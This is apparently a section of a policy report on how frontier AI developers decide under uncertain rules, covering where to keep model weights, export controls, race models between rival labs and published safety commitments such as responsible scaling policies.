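### Which loss is worse, and for whom

A developer has to rank the possible results before it can use maximin, which might seem well suited to losses this serious. The next table therefore describes the results in words.

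| Option | Thieves break into a foreign site | Home site closes for a year | Officials bar moving weights abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home only | No loss | No service anywhere | Home site still serves foreign users |
| Home and two foreign sites | Weights stolen for good | Foreign sites take over | Foreign sites keep the current model but can't receive the next one |

The worst outcome is a year without service if a developer keeps its model weights only in its home country, and theft if it also stores copies abroad. The developer has to decide which loss is worse before it can apply maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome.

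Suppose a year without service would cost the developer 5 billion dollars and a theft only 2 billion, because customers are unlikely to buy from thieves and a newer model will soon replace the stolen one. Maximin then favours spreading copies. But if the thieves use the model to attack hospitals and power grids, and the developer counts 30 billion dollars of damage to other people, a theft costs 32 billion and maximin favours keeping the weights at home.

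The best number of copies reverses in the same way when we average over the odds in the first table. Three copies are best if a theft costs 0.4 times as much as an outage, and one is best if it costs 6.4 times as much. If we also count customers' losses, and they would lose another 10 billion during a year without service, a theft costs about 2.1 times as much as an outage and two copies are best.

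Almost all the difference between these answers comes from harm that the developer would not pay for. It may face lawsuits after a theft, but it would have trouble compensating everyone the stolen model had hurt. So a developer that counts only its own financial losses will probably keep too many copies.

Ranking the losses is necessary for maximin but may not be enough. Thieves can also break into the home site. If the planners add that scenario and rank theft worst, both options have the same worst payoff, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Two foreign sites also rank the same as twenty under maximin, although theft is much more likely with twenty. A developer therefore needs at least rough odds for this decision.

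### How secure the sites are

The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each, according to a summary of the same title from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

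| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

Developers say little in public about which level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. The speaker added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". A later RAND report is consistent with this, suggesting that most frontier developers may already follow the practices that the lower levels require. Both sources are outsiders' estimates, which could easily be a level too high or too low.

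If the estimate is right, most developers could not reliably stop a state determined to steal their weights. The example's 2% chance of theft is much too low for such an attacker. If the chance were 10% a year at each site, a developer with three copies would have a 27% chance of at least one theft a year, and a second copy would be worthwhile only if a theft did less harm than a year without service.

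Unlike weather and power failures, attackers also choose their targets. If two sites are at SL4 and a third, in a rented building abroad, is at SL2, a thief will go to the third. The developer should therefore judge a set of sites by its least secure one, as a worst-case planner would.

Protecting weights does not prevent the theft of algorithmic insights, the know-how for training good models cheaply, which RAND's later report covers. A developer can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but insights are spread through code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A rival with enough chips could use stolen insights to train a similar model. Thieves with few chips gain more from the weights than from the insights, so guarding the weights is most useful against criminals and smaller states.

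### Rules on moving weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It created a new category of controlled goods, 4E091, for the private weights of certain advanced models. BIS argued that such models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

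Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* reports that companies would have needed a US licence to export private model weights if training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) adds that the control also covered models made abroad with American chips, and that open models were exempt because officials thought their benefits outweighed the threat. A developer could therefore have published a model's weights worldwide without a licence, but would have needed one to store a private copy in some foreign data centres.

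The rule also set security conditions for data centre operators that wanted standing approval to receive advanced chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that hold sensitive data, along with checks on staff, owners and suppliers. On the same page, BIS promises industry predictability through a "three-year roadmap".

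The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

A developer that had brought its foreign copies of model weights home by early May would have complied with a rule that nobody enforced. Some of the money spent on the move would still have been useful, since the developer would have had fewer sites to defend. Money spent on licence applications would have had no lasting benefit. Preparations that also make theft harder are therefore a better investment than paperwork for a single rule.

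In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies for export controls, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), companies could not export 14 of them at all and could export the other 26 only with permission. The 14 include core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data.

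China's draft export controls cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreign access through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that a Chinese company running a model on its own cloud abroad could get easier terms, possibly including automatic licences, and that small models that run on a user's device would fall outside the controls.

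The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from 16 October, including transfers already under way. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration to publish models and license them for use overseas. People outside China had been using DeepSeek's models long before that, and registration did not change their online access.

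A Chinese developer that keeps its weights at home and serves foreigners over the internet would therefore face the fewest restrictions, though that could change. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. A developer relying on the exemption for online access should treat any renewed discussion of such restrictions as a signpost.

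An American developer can't count on the same arrangement, because the June directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models wherever the company kept the weights.

### Fewer sites, encrypted spares and serving from home

The simplest defence against theft is to have fewer sites, because the developer can then spend its security budget on one or two buildings and limit how much data leaves them. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and a site may send out only one megabyte a second, which is enough for a lot of text. Copying the weights over that connection would take a thief about 23 days, during which the developer could notice. The limit gives less protection at a busy site, which needs a faster connection, and none against someone who walks out with a disk.

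Keeping the weights at fewer sites does not protect against outages, but storing encrypted copies solves much of that problem. For example, a developer could run the model at one site, store encrypted copies at two others, and split the decryption key into three parts, one for each site, so that any two parts can rebuild it. A thief who breaks into one of the storage sites would get an unreadable file and one part of the key, which is useless alone.

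| Arrangement | Theft of usable weights | No access |
|---|---|---|
| One running copy | 2.0% | 10% |
| Two running copies | 4.0% | 1% |
| Three running copies | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| One running copy, two encrypted spares | 2.0% | 1.9% |

If the running site closes, the developer needs the key parts from both spare sites, so it loses access if either of those closes too. The chance of this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²) = 1.9%. Thieves need to break into either the running site or both spare sites, so the spares add only 0.04 percentage points to the 2% risk of theft. With these odds, spares are better than a single running copy unless a theft would be more than about 200 times as bad as a year without service, and better than two running copies if a theft would be more than about half as bad as that year. A developer could therefore choose spares without agreeing on exactly how bad a theft would be.

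The calculation leaves out the chips needed to run the model. A stored copy costs very little, but it restores the service only if the developer can find enough computing capacity nearby, and after a war or a large outage many other companies will want that capacity too. The developer would have to reserve some in advance, like the reserved power in the siting example.

Encryption protects weights less while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt them. Some chips offer "confidential computing", in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, and the owner releases the key only after checking which software the machine is running. This reduces the risk from staff at a foreign data centre. But a flaw in the chip's design would expose every site that uses that chip, so the developer shouldn't treat a rented foreign site as being as secure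 as its own.

The parts of the decryption key also need to be under different governments. If two of the three sites are in one country, its officials can demand both parts and read the weights. Even if the parts are spread across countries, the developer's own government may treat an encrypted copy abroad as an export, so the developer should ask before sending one. If officials later forbid such transfers, copies already abroad will still back up the current model but not its successor.

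Serving foreign users from data centers at home avoids most of these questions, because the weights stay there and only requests and answers cross the border. Distance adds little delay, since a message crosses the Atlantic and back in less than a tenth of a second and a long answer takes many seconds to write. The delay matters more for live speech. Some customers, such as banks and government departments, may require that their data stay in their country, and a developer that refuses to run the model there will lose them.

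Keeping all model weights at home makes every foreign user depend on the home sites and the home government. It also requires more data centres at home, and several American states are making those harder to build. A developer that can't get power in Texas or Ohio may have to choose between running weights abroad and turning foreign customers away.

A developer can make different choices for different models. A theft of last year's model may do about as much harm as a few months of lost service, so it makes sense to run copies in several countries. The same is true of small models that many people could reproduce. A theft of the newest and most dangerous model would probably harm other people more than any outage would harm the developer. Running that model at one site and keeping encrypted spares suits it better, even if some foreign customers have to wait for access until a successor replaces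 it.

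## Do uncertain rules make developers careful or hurried?

Many safety measures, such as keeping the newest model at a single site, protect other people more than they protect the developer, so how a developer handles uncertain rules matters to outsiders too. In this section, safer behaviour means spending on safeguards earlier, taking risky steps (such as training or releasing a more capable model) more slowly, and not moving work to places with weaker oversight, all of which an outsider could check.

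A developer can be very careful with its own money and still be dangerous to others. If it puts off spending because the rules are unclear, it may delay a security upgrade as readily as a data centre.

### Whose losses the developer counts

The siting table includes only the developer's own money. Suppose the foreign country has weak oversight, and building there causes $3 billion of harm to other people in every scenario. Splitting the project causes half as much. The table shows expected values when the chance of a foreign cut-off is 20%.

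| Option | Own money only | Counting harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Build at home | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Build abroad | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| Split between the two | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Wait a year | 4.9 | 2.5 |

With the same odds and the same rule, a developer builds abroad if it ignores the harm and at home if it counts the harm. Counting the harm lowers the switching point between the two sites from a 28% chance of a cut-off to about 13%.

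A more cautious rule doesn't have the same effect. Maximin favours waiting whether or not the developer counts the harm. After waiting a year, the developer still builds abroad unless a cut-off has come, so in four cases out of five other people suffer the same 3 billion of harm.

Liability can make a developer take the harm into account. Building at home becomes the better choice if the developer expects to pay for more than about 53% of the harm, for example if it sees a 60% chance that a court would make it pay for everything. A developer that follows maxmin expected utility, and can't rule out any probability of liability from zero to one, acts as though it will have to pay in full. Fear of a strict rule can therefore make up for some of a developer's lack of concern for others.

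### Safeguards under a random rule

Economists have studied this effect in detail for carbon taxes, where a company has to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions before it knows what emitting will cost. *Random Carbon Tax Policy and Investment into Emission Abatement Technologies* (Colaneri, Frey and Köck, 2024) models a profit-maximising electricity producer that can invest in filters or clean power plants. The producer can spread the investment over time but can't undo it, and building quickly costs disproportionately more.

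In one set of simulations by Colaneri and colleagues, the producer knows the odds of a tax change. The tax either starts at zero and jumps to a high level after four years on average, or starts high and switches off and on at random. They compare each case with a predictable tax that has the same average. Over 15 years, a producer that used filters and had a fixed output emitted 15% to 27% more on average under the random taxes, because it invested less in filters.

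The producer starts investing while the tax is still zero, because catching up in a hurry after a rise would be expensive. In earlier models by other economists, the producer waited until the government decided, because those models treated the investment as a single purchase that takes effect at once. A producer that expected a rise only once in 20 years, when the true average was once in four years, emitted about 40% more than one with the right odds.

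Random timing made little difference when the clean option was attractive anyway. With clean power plants, which save fuel even without a tax, the producer's average investment after 15 years was 41.5 under a randomly timed tax rise and 41.8 under the predictable tax. By analogy, uncertain rules should do least to discourage safeguards that customers would pay for anyway, such as protection against leaks of their data.

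Colaneri and colleagues then assume that the producer doesn't know the probabilities of different tax levels. The producer now plans as if an opponent chose the tax to hurt it most, anywhere from half to one and a half times the most plausible level. The opponent incurs a penalty for choosing implausible taxes, and a smaller penalty represents greater uncertainty. In this version, greater uncertainty leads to substantially more investment in clean plants.

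This reversal makes sense because, under known odds, a random tax is compared with a predictable one that has the same average. The worst-case producer in effect faces a higher tax as uncertainty grows, and so has a reason to spend more on avoiding it. Colaneri and colleagues don't settle which kind of producer is closer to real investors, but they think the known-odds results matter more for climate policy.

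The worst-case result also assumes that emitting less saves a company money under any carbon tax, but an AI developer can't be sure that a particular safeguard will satisfy whatever rule arrives. Suppose building a safeguard now costs $1 billion and being unprepared for a rule costs $3 billion, including lost sales. The next table shows the cost of each choice.

| Choice | No rule | Rule accepts the safeguard | Rule requires something else |
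|---|---|---|---|
| Build the safeguard now | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wait for the rule | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A developer that weighs scenarios by probability builds the safeguard if the chance of a rule that accepts it is above one third. If only the first two columns are possible, a worst-case planner builds it however unlikely the rule is. If the third column is also possible, the same planner waits, because the worst outcome of building is 4, which is worse than the 3 it risks by waiting. Under minimax regret, the developer still builds, because the greatest regret is 1 for building and 2 for waiting.

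So planning for the strictest rule should speed up safeguards that would count under almost any rule, such as better protection against theft or a way to withdraw a model within hours. It gives a developer much less reason to spend on safeguards that would count under only one rule. For example, earlier spending on blocking jailbreaks would not have helped Anthropic comply with the June order to shut out foreign nationals.

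### Rushing to beat a rule

A company that expects a stricter rule can also act before it arrives. Maoz and Ruble (2025), in *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies*, describe several cases from energy policy. They quote The Economist's observation that American wind power took 25 years to reach 10 gigawatts but only five months of 2012 to go from 50 to 60, as companies raced to qualify for an expiring tax credit. Belgium cut its support for household solar panels in steps on dates announced in advance, and installations jumped just before each cut.

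Their model has many small firms that enter a market as demand grows. The firms know that entry will become more expensive once the industry reaches a certain size, for example because a subsidy ends. They enter gradually at first. Then, while the industry is still some way below that size, many firms enter at once and bring it straight there. After that, growth resumes more slowly.

Some firms may want to get the subsidy, but Maoz and Ruble show that a run happens even if the change raises costs for both existing and new firms. Higher costs discourage later entrants, so firms already in the market can expect less competition. This attracts more firms until the extra supply lowers prices enough to remove the advantage. Runs are larger when the change is larger, and smaller when it also applies to existing firms or its size is uncertain.

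Runs can be wasteful even when the rule is good. In *Caps, Taxes and Runs*, Maoz and Ruble (2022) consider a tax equal to the harm each new entrant does. The run before the tax still leaves society worse off, because firms invest too soon and give up the value of waiting.

Frontier AI has a few large firms instead of many small ones, but this may not matter much, since Maoz and Ruble cite research in which a monopolist also invests faster before a subsidy ends. A more important difference is that wind developers hurried to build turbines, which the government wanted, while an AI developer that expects a licensing rule to exempt models already on the market has a reason to release early and test less. Data centres are harder to rush because a power connection can take years, although a developer can still hurry to get permits.

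Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government's review framework was ready, but the timing alone doesn't show that the company hurried. Officials can weaken the incentive to hurry by applying a new rule to existing models as well as new ones. Keeping the rule's details vague also weakens that incentive but, judging by the carbon-tax results, would probably discourage early spending on safeguards too.

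### Weak rules and shared responsibility

Many companies build products on models that another company developed, so a rule can apply to either company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum safety standard applied only to the company building the product can make the product less safe.

In the model, a general developer first brings the technology to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. In the full model they bargain over the split, but in the invented example below they split revenue equally, and revenue is 4 times the final safety level.

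| Minimum standard | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, the developer spends on safety because its spending raises the final level. Once the specialist has to reach 1.8 regardless, the developer can spend nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist stops as soon as it meets the standard, so the product ends up less safe than without a rule. Only a standard somewhat below the unregulated level has this effect. A standard of 2.4 for the specialist alone would raise safety, though the specialist would bear most of the cost.

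When both companies face a suitable standard, the product is safer and both earn more than with no rule. Each is willing to spend more on safety if it can rely on the other to do the same, and the rule makes that possible.

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) doesn't find the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues do. In its model, several downstream firms compete for customers, and the provider negotiates its fees after investing in safety. A minimum standard for either the provider or the firms raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use a simple cost function and leave out downstream competition.

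Weak rules can therefore backfire, but not every weak rule should be expected to. Tsoy also models only everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. Frontier developers sell many products directly to users, with no specialist to leave the work to. The danger of backfiring is greatest where officials regulate uses, such as medical screening, but not the underlying model.

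### Rivals who share the danger

A developer that wants to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 model of firms racing to adopt a new technology, only the firms' profits were at stake. Newer models add the possibility of a disaster that would end every firm's profits, whichever firm caused it.

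*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that tends to grow with the gap. The model has no regulator, and the firms care only about profit.

Whether firms race or keep a safe pace depends on how the danger of racing compares with the profit from it. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which profit falls with the rival's capability, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the constant rate of disaster during a race is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader would gain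 by slowing down even against a rival that never does. Between these values, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, so neither firm gains by changing course alone.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller dangers are enough to support a safe pace. Between the two limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. A clear rule for both firms could change that expectation, but an unclear rule that each firm thinks might bind only itself probably won't.

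Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide a new model until it deploys it can speed up and build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, with a limit on how high the risk can go, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten that period.

Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm advances until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. Each firm suspects that the other may be a reckless type that never stops. Both race until disaster if there is little trust, but will probably stop if there is a lot. In between, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop. Very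 quick detection solves this problem, since a firm that stops will then see its rival follow almost at once.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three developers. The numbers are inputs to a scenario rather than estimates, and many come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the developers race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the chance would be 47%.

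If only one developer adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this reduction is only about 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Uncertain rules can easily produce this situation, because one developer may slow down for a rule that its rivals don't expect.

Rules that require more safety work without limiting speed also lose some of their effect. In Gan's model, when safety research rises from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power, developers feel safer going faster and raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord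 commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the incentive to race stays as strong as before.

The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The model also omits developers' current sales, which in reality give them a reason to divert computing power from research. The finding that one company's restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule seems more reliable than any of the figures.

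### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants recruited online played rival companies, and each player chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in every round, whatever the rival did.

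The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. A group with a 10% maximum risk, which the experimenters added later, did differ from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to one caption, unsafe play was more common at the higher risks, while the regressions suggest it was less common.

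They found other patterns when they analysed the data afterwards, using 2,888 choices by 338 people, and the clearest was imitation. After a rival's unsafe move, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one of the two fullest models, when both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that was barely statistically significant. In the other model, the increase was smaller and could easily be due to chance. For players who had just chosen unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with more unsafe play.

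The experiment is therefore modest evidence that developers will copy a rival's shortcuts, and weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Unlike the players, an executive has advisers, months to decide and a reputation to protect. The players also risked only their own points, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would hold back to protect other people.

### How companies behave when the law is unsettled

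Some companies make large investments even while climate rules are unsettled. In *Regulatory Uncertainty* (2009), the management researchers Volker Hoffmann, Thomas Trautmann and Jens Hamprecht studied German power generators while the future of the European Union's emissions trading scheme was unclear. They found that companies invested for reasons that included securing scarce resources before competitors did, using resources they already had, and easing pressure from governments and the public.

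Developers have similar motives, since sites with power are scarce and governments are watching. But the study explains why companies invest and doesn't show whether they become safer. A power company that invests before the rules are clear may be building a cleaner plant or committing itself to a dirty one for decades. Likewise, a developer that doesn't wait for clear rules might be spending on security or on a larger training run.

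The statistical evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Colaneri and colleagues cite a study by Berestycki and others that measured uncertainty about climate policy from newspaper coverage. When uncertainty was higher, carbon-intensive industries invested substantially less. They may have built fewer polluting plants or installed fewer filters on old ones, and total investment doesn't show which.

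The most encouraging evidence concerns companies that cut pollution to prevent a law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, sets out the theory. Citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so a company can discourage them by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require. Suppose a law would be worth 5 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 2. If a company voluntarily provides benefits worth slightly more than 3, the law would add less than 2, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. The company has then done less than the law would have required.

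Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more in states where membership was higher. Membership is an indirect measure, and states with many conservationists may differ in other ways, such as how much customers care about pollution. But the result fits the theory, and it concerns safety improvements instead of investment in general.

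It applies only in part to AI. Citizens need time and money to campaign for a state law, so a company can gain by conceding enough that the campaign isn't worth the effort. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with a letter. When officials can act that easily, a developer has to offer nearly everything they want before they will leave it alone, so it gains little by offering early. The developer also has to know what officials want. A chemical company could assume that regulators wanted lower releases, but Anthropic received its directive even after testing safeguards with the government.

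Self-regulation is a more promising response to slower threats, such as a bill in Congress or a state ballot measure, whose supporters say publicly what they want and need months to build a majority. Even then, if one company's safeguards persuade legislators to drop a bill, its rivals escape the law too, so each company has a reason to leave the safeguards to others.

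## Safety commitments written before the rules are known

Although each company has reasons to leave safeguards to others, most large developers have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. They wrote these policies before knowing which laws would apply, so the policies are decision rules for deep uncertainty. Each company names abilities to test for and actions to take if a model has them, as in a plan with signposts and triggers. Each also keeps some right to relax its commitments, and most of the disagreement about these policies is over that right.

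### Triggers and escape clauses

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" in an area if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. For self-improvement, a model counts as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

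Google DeepMind calls its triggers "critical capability levels". One level in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework concerns models that substantially speed up AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Before releasing a model that has reached such a level, the company makes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from possible disasters. Meta will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it can't reduce the risk, and it won't release one that would significantly help an attacker.

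Anthropic's current obligations are mostly about disclosure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own duties, which include a list of safety goals and regular risk reports with some outside review. The policy still has thresholds, including for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

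The next table shows when each company may do less than its policy would otherwise suggest, and which approach that resembles. The Anthropic entry uses the terms adopted in February 2026.

| Company | When it may relax | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Weighing by expected harm |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | Keeping options open |
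| Meta | Attackers could do the same without the model | Weighing by expected harm |
| Anthropic | Its leaders think it isn't ahead of competitors, or that the risk of catastrophe isn't significant | Guarding against the worst outcome, but only when that is cheap |

The triggers are cautious, since a company that reaches one must act even if it thinks a disaster unlikely. OpenAI's clause rests on a different argument, that if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one more model adds little harm and strict safeguards would be a heavy burden for a small benefit. OpenAI may use the clause only if it confirms the rival's release, publicly acknowledges that it is relaxing its safeguards, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

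These conditions prevent a quick race to the bottom, but if every developer reasons this way, five of them can each add a small risk and together add a large one. One careless company can also lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

Changes in the law need no clause of their own, because all four companies keep the right to amend their policies.

### From a pledge to a plan

Anthropic's safety commitments used to be stronger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend this kind of fixed standard, which doesn't depend on what other companies do. But the commitment had an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its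 own, and would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it said it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It now promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders think both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

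Critics replied that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on other companies, it could have written that into the policy. The old exception is a partial answer, but it applied only when a rival had passed a capability threshold or was about to. Under the new terms, Anthropic would stop only if it were ahead. Frontier developers are usually close in capability, so that condition may rarely be met.

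*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. It cautions that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new goals and risk reports still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

Anthropic has used its freedom to revise its safety commitments, going from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

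Anthropic records changes to its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic reported success in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Outsiders can check that the goal didn't change, but they have to trust Anthropic's comparison.

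Meeting a goal also doesn't show that the goal was enough. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models because it thought its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for stronger models.

### Why a company might tie its own hands

Revisable terms suit a world in which rules keep changing. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for binding terms in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. If the seller would accept $16,000, the buyer gets that price because the bet makes a higher offer too expensive for him. The bet works only if the seller can see it and breaking it is costly.

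A hypothetical race between a developer and its rival shows how this could work for safety. Each earns $5 billion if both go slowly and $2 billion if both race. If only one races, it earns $7 billion and the other earns nothing. The rival chooses first and knows the developer's policy.

If the developer makes no commitment, it will race whatever the rival does, because racing earns it 7 billion instead of 5 billion if the rival goes slowly, and 2 billion instead of nothing if the rival races. The rival expects this and races too. If the developer promises to go slowly no matter what, the rival races and earns 7 billion. The best policy is to promise to go slowly if the rival does and race if it doesn't. The rival then earns 5 billion by going slowly and 2 billion by racing, so it goes slowly.

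A strong commitment can include a clause that releases a company when its rivals race. A clause that lets the company race after its rivals have slowed down is damaging, and an unlimited right to amend the policy allows this. For the promise to be believable, breaking it must cost the company more than the 2 billion it could gain by racing at that point.

A penalty that large can cost the developer money if the rules turn out differently. Suppose the promise has already gained the developer 3 billion when a new law requires another kind of safeguard, and keeping the old promise as well would waste 4 billion. If breaking the promise costs 5 billion, the developer will keep it and lose 4 billion, so making it was worthwhile only if the chance of such a law was below 75%. If breaking it costs 2.5 billion, the developer will break it and still be 0.5 billion ahead, so the promise was worth making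 however likely the law was.

The penalty should therefore be larger than the temptation, but not much larger. In practice, companies can't set it that precisely, because most of the penalty for breaking a safety policy is lost trust. They can reduce the waste by promising a result instead of a method. A promise to protect model weights against criminal groups will outlast most changes in the law, while a promise to use a particular security product may not.

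Binding terms can also influence governments. If Anthropic had published a rule before June 2026 that it would withdraw a model within hours of a sufficiently serious jailbreak, officials might have had less reason to send a directive, although they would still have had to agree that this jailbreak was serious. A company can point to a published limit when it refuses officials, as a negotiator points to instructions from head office. But a government can respond by punishing the company, as it did in Anthropic's fight with the Defense Department, which began over the company's limits on military use of its models.

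The penalties for breaking a safety policy seem fairly small so far. Anthropic replaced its best-known pledge in February, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors may have had many other reasons to buy, but the change evidently didn't deter them.

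### What the White House Accord binds companies to

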